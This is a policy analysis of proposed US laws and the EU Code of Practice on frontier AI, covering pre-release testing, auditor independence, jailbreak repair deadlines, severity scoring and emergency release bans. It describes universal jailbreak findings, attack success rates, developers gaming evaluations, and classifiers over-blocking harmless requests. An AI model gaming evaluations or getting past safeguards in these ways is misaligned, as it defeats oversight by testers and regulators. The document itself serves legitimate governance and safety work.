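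The FRONTIER Act has nearly the opposite gap. Its licensed assessors, the independent verification organisations, could demand access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for their work. But they would mostly judge whether a company manages its risks well, and the bill doesn't expressly entitle them to a version of the model without safeguards. A drafter could combine the two lists and name that version explicitly.

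If the tests run on the developer's own computers, the developer can record the testers' questions and later train a model to handle them. Using government computers prevents this, but the government then has to buy or rent enough hardware to run a very large model. A workable compromise is to run the tests on the developer's computers, forbid the developer to keep or read the questions, and have an auditor check that it complies.

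More access doesn't help much if testers don't know what to do with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, argues that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that don't yet exist. That claim is probably too strong for hacking tests, which testers already run, but fair for detecting hidden goals. The law could require developers to give testers query access to every covered model and a version of it without safeguards, and require access to internals and training records only when test results are alarming or don't make sense. This would keep the most sensitive material with the developer most of the time.

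### Who does the testing

Warner has a good reason to choose the NSA, because it knows more than a civilian agency about how foreign governments attack computer systems. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems itself, so a French hospital or a German carmaker may be less willing to buy an American model if the NSA has had a complete copy of it. A developer would find it hard to reassure them. Having CAISI do the testing, with NSA specialists lent to it for classified work, would reduce that worry a little.

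LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Nobody could release a covered system, even an open-source one, unless its developer had complied with the programme's rules. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date makes sense in a field that changes this fast, but companies could also wait for the programme to end.

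Private evaluators can pay higher salaries than the government, so they may recruit more easily, but their income comes from the companies they evaluate. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither an auditor nor the developer it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. An agency could instead assign auditors and charge developers for the audits.

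People also move between these jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, says that California will need to strengthen its pool of evaluators to make its frontier AI law work. By the time the report appeared, one co-author had joined Anthropic and one adviser had joined OpenAI. Neither move is improper, and a rule barring anyone with a past or future tie to a developer might leave almost nobody to do the testing. It would be more realistic to require testers to wait before joining a company whose model they have just examined.

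Warner's bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that supply their software, try models in a secure NSA facility before release. A power company could find out whether a new model can break into its control systems and have time to fix them. The executive order has officials help choose early partners for much the same reason. The Cato Institute's warning about "weaponization" concerned the choice of partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Published criteria for admission would make such abuse harder.

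### Which government goes first

In September 2026 the US government asked to test new models before UK AISI does. This is understandable, because if an American company's model can find flaws in American military systems, US officials would rather not learn that from another country, even a close ally.

The delay depends on whether the other country has to wait until the Americans have finished. If each government takes 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days, or about 122% of Epoch's seven weeks, while testing at the same time takes 30. Developers would probably respond to the longer wait by dropping the British test, which would be a loss because the better-funded UK AISI may find things that CAISI misses.

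A US statute could give American testers a short head start, perhaps five days, and then let allied governments begin whether or not the Americans were ready. It could also require CAISI to share its results with allies unless a named official decided in writing that a particular finding was too sensitive. Neither rule would oblige Britain to share anything in return. That would require an agreement between the two governments.

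### Outside evaluators in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) relies more on evaluators outside government. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

A signatory to the Code writes a model report that describes the model, its risks, the tests and the safeguards. It must give this report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In some circumstances it may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report first. The Code therefore guarantees the Office a document, possibly on the day of release, but not a period of access to the model before then. The Office can demand access under a separate enforcement power.

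Signatories also commit to having independent outside evaluators test the model. The Code calls for giving them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of enough time for most risks, which is close to the American 30 days.

A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or safer. It is also exempt if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Few evaluators are available, so companies could use this second exemption often. An American drafter who copied it could require the company to ask CAISI to name an evaluator before claiming that none was available.

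### Testing again after an update

Developers change their models after release, sometimes every few weeks. A full review of each change would be too burdensome and would delay repairs. When Anthropic added a classifier to block the jailbreak in Amazon's report, a 21-day wait would have helped only the people using the jailbreak. Changes that only strengthen safeguards should therefore require just a notice.

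The duty in the FRONTIER Act to report again after a "substantial modification" covers publishing weights and significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature. This wording leaves a gap, because a developer could train a released model further and make it twice as good at hacking without changing how it deploys the model. The developer might have to report the result as a new model, but the bill doesn't define when an old model becomes a new one. Officials would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and they could order a very large developer to get an extra assessment after such a modification. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes a similar reporting duty for "new or substantially modified" models in Illinois.

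A more reliable rule would depend on what the updated model can do. The developer would run a short standard test on each update, and a large improvement would trigger a new review. Suppose a model broke into eight of 50 simulated networks at its last full review. An update that breaks into nine could go ahead, while one that breaks into 15 would go back to the testers. The developer would have to compare each update with the last version that outsiders fully tested. Otherwise the model could go from eight to 15 in seven small steps without triggering a review. Adding new tools, weakening safeguards or publishing the weights should trigger a review whatever the score.

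### Protecting the model and trade secrets

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without safeguards, so every extra copy adds to the danger that testing is supposed to reduce. Warner's bill would send the weights to the NSA without specifying how the agency must store them or when it must delete them. The executive order's voluntary framework is more careful on paper. Under the Federal Register text, access comes with requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. A statute could avoid most of the problem by leaving the weights on the developer's computers unless testers show why they need a copy.

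Warner's bill could also give AI developers early access to their competitors' models. Its test facility would be open to companies whose software is used by critical infrastructure operators, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which also build AI models. Google's engineers could test OpenAI's next model a few weeks before release. The bill would limit what researchers publish about proprietary information, but a rival can profit from what it learns without publishing it. The law should bar developers of competing models from this early access, or at least bar the staff who build those models.

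Developers have similar worries about auditors. Roll Call reported that a director at NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audit and data-sharing requirements in the earlier House draft because they could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act lets large developers restrict their compliance auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to work on company premises. These limits could prevent a proper audit, because an auditor can't memorize the figures in thousands of pages of test logs. For the licensed assessors of very large developers, the bill allows only reasonable, narrowly tailored protections and requires the assessors to describe any material limit in their reports. The same rules would suit compliance auditors.

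The FRONTIER Act also exempts assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. That exemption applies only to the section on licensed assessors. A developer that sends the government an unredacted transparency report under another section would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. The general exemption is fairly broad, but agencies and courts can dispute what it covers.

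### What the US Constitution allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applied it to inspections of business premises in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant when an owner refused to let them in. They could get one fairly easily by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral inspection plan.

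Inspectors need no warrant in a "closely regulated" industry if the government has a substantial interest, warrantless inspections are necessary, and the statute limits the inspectors' discretion (*New York v. Burger*, 1987). AI development probably doesn't qualify as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court listed only four industries that it had ever treated this way: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated them for centuries. The Court also held that hotels must be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for their guest registers before they can be penalized for refusing it.

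A drafter can satisfy *Patel* by giving developers a few days to challenge a demand for access before a judge. Testing before release doesn't depend on surprise, so the government loses hardly anything by waiting. Requiring developers to deliver a model or records, rather than having inspectors go through their offices, also helps. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency can generally demand records if it has the authority, the demand is reasonably definite and the records are relevant.

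Trade secrets raise a different question, because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the use and disclosure of data it had given the Environmental Protection Agency in order to sell its products. The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. It held that disclosure could be a taking of data that Monsanto submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not of data it submitted later, knowing that the agency might disclose them. A statute should therefore state from the start what officials may do with a developer's information, because the government could owe compensation if Congress promised secrecy and later withdrew the promise.

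The government would argue that a developer, like Monsanto, accepts the conditions in return for permission to sell a dangerous product. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) weakens this argument somewhat, because the Court held that the right to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. But the Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, and a model that can attack a power grid looks more like a pesticide. Still, the government's argument works only for products a company wants to sell. If the law also covers models used internally, the developer gets no permission to sell in exchange for its secrets, and the government would have to rely on strict confidentiality instead.

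Requiring publication carries the greatest legal risk. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. A duty to allow testing by officials who must keep what they learn secret is much easier to defend in court than a duty to publish training methods or show them to a competitor.

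### What happens to the findings

Under Warner's bill, the NSA would turn its findings into guidance that developers could follow or ignore. The guidance has no deadline, so it might arrive after release. Officials could be more useful even without the power to delay a model. The law could require them to send the developer a written summary five days before the testing period ends, and require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release. A company that released a model after a warning would have to explain why, and a court could review the exchange if something went wrong.

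The FRONTIER Act sensibly requires the licensed assessor to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before officials read it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the assessor how it will respond. But assessors need to report only once every six months unless something important changes. At Epoch's median pace, three or four models could reach the top of the index between two routine reports, so this schedule can't replace testing each model before release.

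The public should get less detail than the government, because a full account of how testers got past a safeguard would show others how to do it. The FRONTIER Act requires a redacted version within 30 days and lets officials challenge redactions that go too far. For tests before release, a one-page notice would often be enough. It could name the testers and state how many days they had, which kinds of access they got, what the developer refused to show them and whether any serious objection remained when the model came out. A hospital choosing a model could learn a lot from that page, even without technical details.

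## Writing the duty to maintain safeguards and respond to jailbreaks

Testing before release shows how well a model's safeguards work at that time. After release, thousands of people may try to get past them, and the developer will keep changing the model and its filters. A law on safeguards therefore has to specify how strong they must be and what the developer must do when somebody finds a jailbreak.

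### Why a law can't demand a model without jailbreaks

Probably no useful model could comply with the simplest rule, which would forbid developers to offer any model that someone can jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. People can word the same request in endless ways, and a developer can prepare for only some of them. A model that refused everything would comply, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calls such a system "vacuously safe" and recommends reading safety scores alongside capability scores.

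The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find, which matters more in practice. A model that takes experts a month to break is much safer than one that a teenager can break in an afternoon. Government tests have found large differences. In 2025, UK AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The same year, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The public knows of CAISI's favourable 2026 verdict on Fable 5's safeguards only through Anthropic.

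A ban on jailbreaks would also put every developer permanently in breach, so officials could choose which company to punish. Congress could instead impose a duty that some developers can meet.

| Duty | How a developer proves compliance | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a tested level of resistance | An outside tester attacks the product with private tests | Train on likely attacks, refuse too much, or tighten the filters during the test |
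| Follow a reasonable process | Auditors check plans, test records and monitoring logs | Write an undemanding plan, or keep bad news out of the records |
| Repair findings by a deadline | Dated reports and a retest of the repair | Grade findings too low, block only the reported wording, or ignore reports |

### A tested level of resistance

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests safeguards, has shown what such a test could look like. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5, at a cost of about $58 each, and 249 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6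 Sol, and put the cost of finding one in either at more than $14,200.

A statute could set a minimum cost of this kind, say $10,000. The figure would need regular review because attackers' tools get cheaper. Meeting the minimum also wouldn't guarantee much about a model's safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this criticism of FAR.AI's test comes from inside the organization.

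FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also proposes a minimum standard under which no known or easily discovered jailbreak should reliably get practical help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Several frontier developers already use the defences this standard relies on, so a company would have trouble arguing that the standard was impossible to meet.

A legal test also has to specify how many attempts an attacker gets. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical misuse, its November reports give 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success against the first model and 95% against the second. Real attempts aren't independent, but according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds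 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. A developer can lower the attacker's chances by detecting repeated attempts and suspending the account, but a test of single requests wouldn't measure this. Anthropic similarly argued in a November paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

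Testers usually have another AI system grade the answers, and that system makes mistakes. The grader in an October 2025 benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, had a 17.1% false-safe rate and a 29.7% false-unsafe rate. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are dangerous. At those rates, the grader would catch about 41 of them and flag about 282 harmless answers. The model's failure rate would appear to be 32% instead of 5%. Human experts would have to check the flagged answers, and a sample of the rest, before anyone imposed a penalty.

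Testers should keep their prompts private and run some tests through ordinary customer accounts, so the developer can't prepare for them. They should also send harmless requests, so the developer can't pass by refusing nearly everything.

The required level of safeguards should depend on what the model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, each with its own required safeguards, like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Under this system, a model that knew almost nothing about biology would not need an elaborate biology classifier. The proposal gives the agencies six months to set these levels, which seems short given how much testers still disagree about methods.

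### A reasonable process

Congress could instead require developers to identify a model's dangers, choose safeguards, test them, monitor use and correct what goes wrong. The EU's Code of Practice works largely this way. METR (2025) drew mainly on the Code to write a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer, with some example wording and some blanks for the company to fill in. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published their own safety policies, so a duty to follow these steps would in part make existing promises enforceable.

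A developer under this duty can replace a safeguard as soon as it finds a better one, which is an advantage while safeguard methods are still at an early stage. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, referred to the "nascent state" of these measures and described their known limits in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025).

The blanks could let a company promise to test its safeguards "periodically" and then test them once a year. Developers may also avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone sue them for negligence, according to legal scholars cited by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A statute could discourage this by making it a breach not to record a test or a jailbreak report.

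Auditors and courts would need something to compare a developer's process with, and the obvious choice is what other frontier developers do. Because the whole industry may be careless, the statute could treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence. A federal appeals court applied the same idea in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), when it held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios even though most of their competitors lacked them too.

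### Repair by a deadline

People will find jailbreaks, so the law could require developers to repair them. For a model running on the developer's own computers, it might allow one day to contain a critical jailbreak and a week to repair it, and a month to repair a moderate one. The developer could contain a jailbreak by switching off one feature or sending suspicious requests to an older model. If that failed, officials might want the power to withdraw the model, and that power needs its own procedure.

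The easiest way for a developer to cheat is to block the exact wording in the report but not close variations, so someone else should retest the repair with new variations. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 had a similar check, in which CAISI tested the new safeguards. The new classifier still let the technique through in a small fraction of cases, but Anthropic claimed that the answers would not be detailed enough to help an attacker, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. A legal definition of "repaired" would have to allow for such remaining failures, because otherwise no repair would ever qualify.

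Combining all three duties would probably work best. Every covered developer would follow a documented process, the outside test would set a fairly low minimum, and the deadlines would apply to any jailbreak that got past both.

### The severity score

Deadlines that depend on severity need an agreed way to measure it. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft that Anthropic published soon afterwards covers only cyber jailbreaks. Its scale runs from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

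- Capability gain: how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that already exist?
- Breadth: on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the total, for instance because the jailbreak produced a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

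In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published version 1.0 of a very similar framework. The framework scores each question from 0 to 3 and groups the questions into severity and likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Congress would do better to tell an agency to adopt and update a scale than to write version 1.0 into a statute.

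Other groups measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × flexibility across subjects + 0.3 × danger of the output)

A jailbreak that works on every tested vendor and model gets four points regardless of what it produces. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, is developing a broader score that also covers problems such as poisoned training data. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an AI agent took. This exposed a failure in one defence where no attacks were recorded as successful but the agent still took an action outside its permitted area. Such a grade is useful after an incident, but officials can't use it to judge how bad an unused jailbreak might become.

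Critics mostly object to who controls the scale. Resilient Cyber wants a body such as OWASP to own it, because companies would otherwise maintain the system for grading their own products. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes a similar point in its title, although it agrees with Anthropic that the June jailbreak was minor at most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the shared scale but warn that developers, who like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, have a reason to grade findings too low. They suggest allowing appeals to an independent expert.

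### Where the comparison with software flaws fails

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. With a shared score, a company and an official can discuss a flaw without arguing about what "serious" means. But jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that matter for a legal duty.

Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that came to light in December 2021, has the maximum CVSS score of 10, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*. In an example from Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that let a model find this flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when nothing else could find it, but would score 0 today, because every scanner can. The score changes because of the available alternatives, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

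This moving baseline is a sensible way to measure danger, but it could make a poor legal standard. Suppose an attacker can get the same help from Grok for $58. A jailbreak of a better-protected model then adds little danger, so the jailbreak's score falls and the model's developer gets longer to repair it. One careless company could therefore lower the standard for everybody. A developer could also delay a repair until competitors caught up and then claim that the jailbreak no longer mattered. The statute could prevent this delay by freezing the score on the day the jailbreak is reported. It could also exclude from the baseline any model whose developer is in breach of the safeguard duty. That exclusion would overstate the danger somewhat, but it would stop one developer's breach from weakening the duty for others.

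Repairing a jailbreak also differs from repairing a software flaw. A company that fixes a software flaw has to wait for its customers to install the fix. An AI developer can change the safeguards on a hosted model for everyone at once, which justifies shorter deadlines, but can't do this for an open-weight model. Software repairs also usually last, whereas someone may get around a new classifier with different wording a week later. The law has to specify whether that counts as a new jailbreak with a new deadline or a failed repair. Retesting with variations of the original jailbreak would help to decide.

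CVSS has worked badly as a basis for deadlines. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a method based on more factors, including whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. A jailbreak deadline should also depend on whether anyone is exploiting the jailbreak, and on what the model can reach, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do less damage than a jailbroken agent with control of a company's servers.

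### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table gives the jailbreak that Amazon found in Fable 5 a rough score, based on the public record and using the Forum's range of 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware describes only the two ends of each range, so the scores in between are estimates. The last column scores an invented case in which a stranger posts a reusable text online that lets beginners get expert help from a leading model with two separate tasks, writing malware and finding unknown flaws.

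| Question | Amazon finding, on Anthropic's account | Amazon finding, on officials' account | Invented universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Result | 0, whatever the other scores | 10 out of 12 | 12 out of 12 |

The result for the Amazon finding depends almost entirely on capability gain, that is, whether the technique unlocked Mythos-level abilities, as officials claimed, or only work that weaker models could also do. Settling this requires testing other models on the same tasks, and the company whose product is at stake should not be the only one to run those tests.

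Even a neutral reviewer would have to decide which models count as widely available, and whether to judge a jailbreak by its best answer or its typical one. Amazon got one exploit demonstration among a larger number of reported flaws. Anthropic's draft lowers the capability gain if an expert has to sort the good answers from the bad, but lets one sufficiently dangerous answer raise the final level. Discoverability is also uncertain, because the prompt was reportedly simple enough that others could easily have tried it.

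The invented jailbreak seems straightforward, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates a similar public prompt as critical in its examples. But this jailbreak would also score 0 if a free open-weight model could already do the same work for a beginner.

Safeguards can fail even when the score is low. The list of uses Anthropic published in July includes exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should block. By that standard, the classifier failed in the demonstration, even if the demonstration helped nobody. A statute should therefore require the developer to record and repair such failures, and use the score only to decide how quickly the developer must act.

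### What a stricter classifier costs

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin stops more attacks but also more ordinary work. In an example from the Resilient Cyber article, the writer asked Fable 5 to help find research on jailbreaks, and the system passed him to an older model.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company receives 10 million coding and security requests a day, of which 10,000 are dangerous. Its old classifier catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The new one catches 99% and wrongly blocks 3%.

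| | Old classifier | New classifier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked | 9,000 | 9,900 | +900 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 1,000 | 100 | −900 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 99,900 | 299,700 | +199,800 |

The new classifier blocks 222 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if the dangerous requests could lead to an attack on a hospital. But if only 100 of the 10 million requests are dangerous, the classifier stops nine more of them and blocks about 200,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 22,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped. The ratio depends heavily on how rare dangerous requests are, which developers know only approximately.

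If each wrongly blocked request loses somebody five minutes, the additional blocks in the first case waste about 16,650 hours a day. Many of the people affected would be defenders, because checking code for flaws looks much the same whether the person plans to fix them or exploit them. Passing the request to an older model, as Fable 5 does, reduces this loss, and so does giving verified security teams a version with looser filters.

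A law that punishes missed attacks but not wrongful blocks will push developers towards blocking too much. Requiring them to measure and publish both rates would let officials and customers see how much legitimate use is being blocked. A fixed limit on wrongful blocks would be riskier, since a developer facing an urgent jailbreak may need to exceed it for a few days.

### Who must hear about a jailbreak, and how fast

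People who find jailbreaks often have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. The two companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks accepted only approved researchers, who had to sign indefinite confidentiality agreements. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

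Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for findings, and it covers only Fable 5.

The bills deal mainly with incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Warner's Secure AI Act would create a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, modelled on aviation's. A duty based on incidents could miss a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet, so drafters should name jailbreaks separately.

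A workable rule might require every covered developer to run a reporting channel all year, acknowledge each report within a day and score its severity within three days. The developer would tell CAISI about a high or critical finding within 24 hours of scoring it, and report the rest as quarterly totals. To stop developers from delaying the score, CAISI could accept reports directly. Twenty-four hours is too short for a full explanation, so the first notice should only have to state the affected model, the type of danger and any temporary measures.

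Other developers may need to know too, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and the government at the same time, and coordinate publication. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process, although developers can still ignore it.

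Everyone who receives a report should keep the details secret until the developer fixes the problem or a time limit passes, so that the developer can't keep the finding hidden indefinitely. For hosted models, 30 days with one possible extension might be enough. After that, the researcher could describe the problem in general terms. Prompts and harmful answers may need to stay secret for longer, especially for open-weight models.

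A competitor's report of a jailbreak needs the same treatment as anyone else's, but with some added caution. Competitors often have the skill to find serious flaws, but they may exaggerate the danger or withhold a finding until the week the other company launches a product. The law could require a developer that finds a jailbreak in another company's model to report it within three days and disclose its commercial interests. A neutral tester would then reproduce the result before officials acted on it, and would try the same technique on the reporting developer's own models.

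### Protecting researchers, and Warner's ban on circumvention software

A researcher who tests safeguards usually breaks the developer's terms of use, because testing involves asking for forbidden things. The developer can close the account and perhaps sue. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a researcher looking for harmful answers rather than a conventional security flaw.

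Congress could protect people who test safeguards in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution and account bans. To qualify, a researcher would have to report a serious finding promptly, generate only as much dangerous material as necessary to demonstrate it, leave other people's systems alone and respect the secrecy period. A criminal caught with a jailbreak would have a weak claim to be a researcher unless they had reported it before the investigation began.

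One of Senator Warner's bills could do the opposite. The SAFE AI Act, which is separate from his Secure AI Act, would "prohibit software designed to circumvent AI safety controls", according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The bill targets AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, so the ban is presumably aimed at software that strips the safeguards from image generators. There is a good case for banning the sale of such software.

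The office's summary mentions no exception for research. FAR.AI designed software to get past safety controls by combining more than 60 published jailbreak techniques. Developers' red teams use similar programs, and so would anyone checking compliance with a tested level of resistance. Read broadly, the ban would make the other safeguard duties harder to enforce. It might also miss many ordinary jailbreaks, because text pasted into a chatbot may not count as software.

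US copyright law has had this problem for decades. It bans tools for breaking digital locks, and its exceptions for security research have repeatedly needed extending. Warner could avoid much of this problem by limiting the ban to people who distribute a tool intending others to use it to make illegal material. He could also expressly exempt good-faith testing, including the sharing of test software among researchers, developers and government testers.

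## Giving the government power to stop a release, and courts power to review it

A developer may fail to contain a jailbreak, or testers may find a danger that no safeguard can control. The government then needs the power to keep the model off the market or take it down. Congress could require a licence before release, let an official stop a model and have a court review the decision afterwards, or let only a judge stop one.

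These designs differ in who is harmed by delays and mistakes. Under a licence, a slow decision or mistaken refusal harms the developer and its customers, because the model stays unavailable until an official approves it. If only a judge can stop a release, the public bears the risk until the judge rules.

| | Licence, as for new drugs | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
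|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Proof | The developer shows that the product is safe enough | The secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The secretary determines that a listed incident has happened | The department shows a near-term risk of catastrophe |
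| Speed | Months | Same day | Same day | Up to the judge |
| Duration | Until approval | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit | Not public |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Developer and customers | Developer and customers | Developer and customers | The public |

### A licence before release

A drug company must give the Food and Drug Administration substantial evidence, mostly from controlled trials, that a new drug works and is safe enough to sell. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application, or six for urgent drugs. If the agency doesn't decide, the company can't sell the drug.

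This system suits AI models badly. AI has no equivalent of a clinical trial that can show a model is safe, so the agency would have to approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them. Approval would also be too slow, since a leading model typically keeps its lead for only about seven weeks.

A licensing system still needs an emergency power, because some dangers emerge only after approval. Drug law therefore lets the health secretary suspend an approved drug at once if it is an "imminent hazard". In 1977 the secretary used this power against phenformin, a diabetes drug, but gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments. A federal court upheld the decision in *Forsham v. Califano*. Hospitals that had built a model into their daily work might need a similar transition period, if the danger allowed it.

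None of the main federal bills of 2026 would require a licence. The 2025 Senate bill for an Energy Department testing programme came closest, because it made compliance a condition of release. Merger law is milder than licensing. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, but the government must go to court to stop them. A similar rule for AI would give the government a period to test a model and require a judge's order to block its release. If the agency did nothing, the release would go ahead.

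### The commerce secretary's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, in the July text on Representative Trahan's website, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

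The word "imminent" restricts the secretary less than one would expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", which doesn't require the harm itself to be close. A model could pose a present risk of an attack that nobody expects for five years. A tighter definition would cover only harm that could happen before the developer fixed the problem or a court ruled.

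In an emergency, the secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery and lapse within 45 days. The secretary couldn't issue another one on the same facts.

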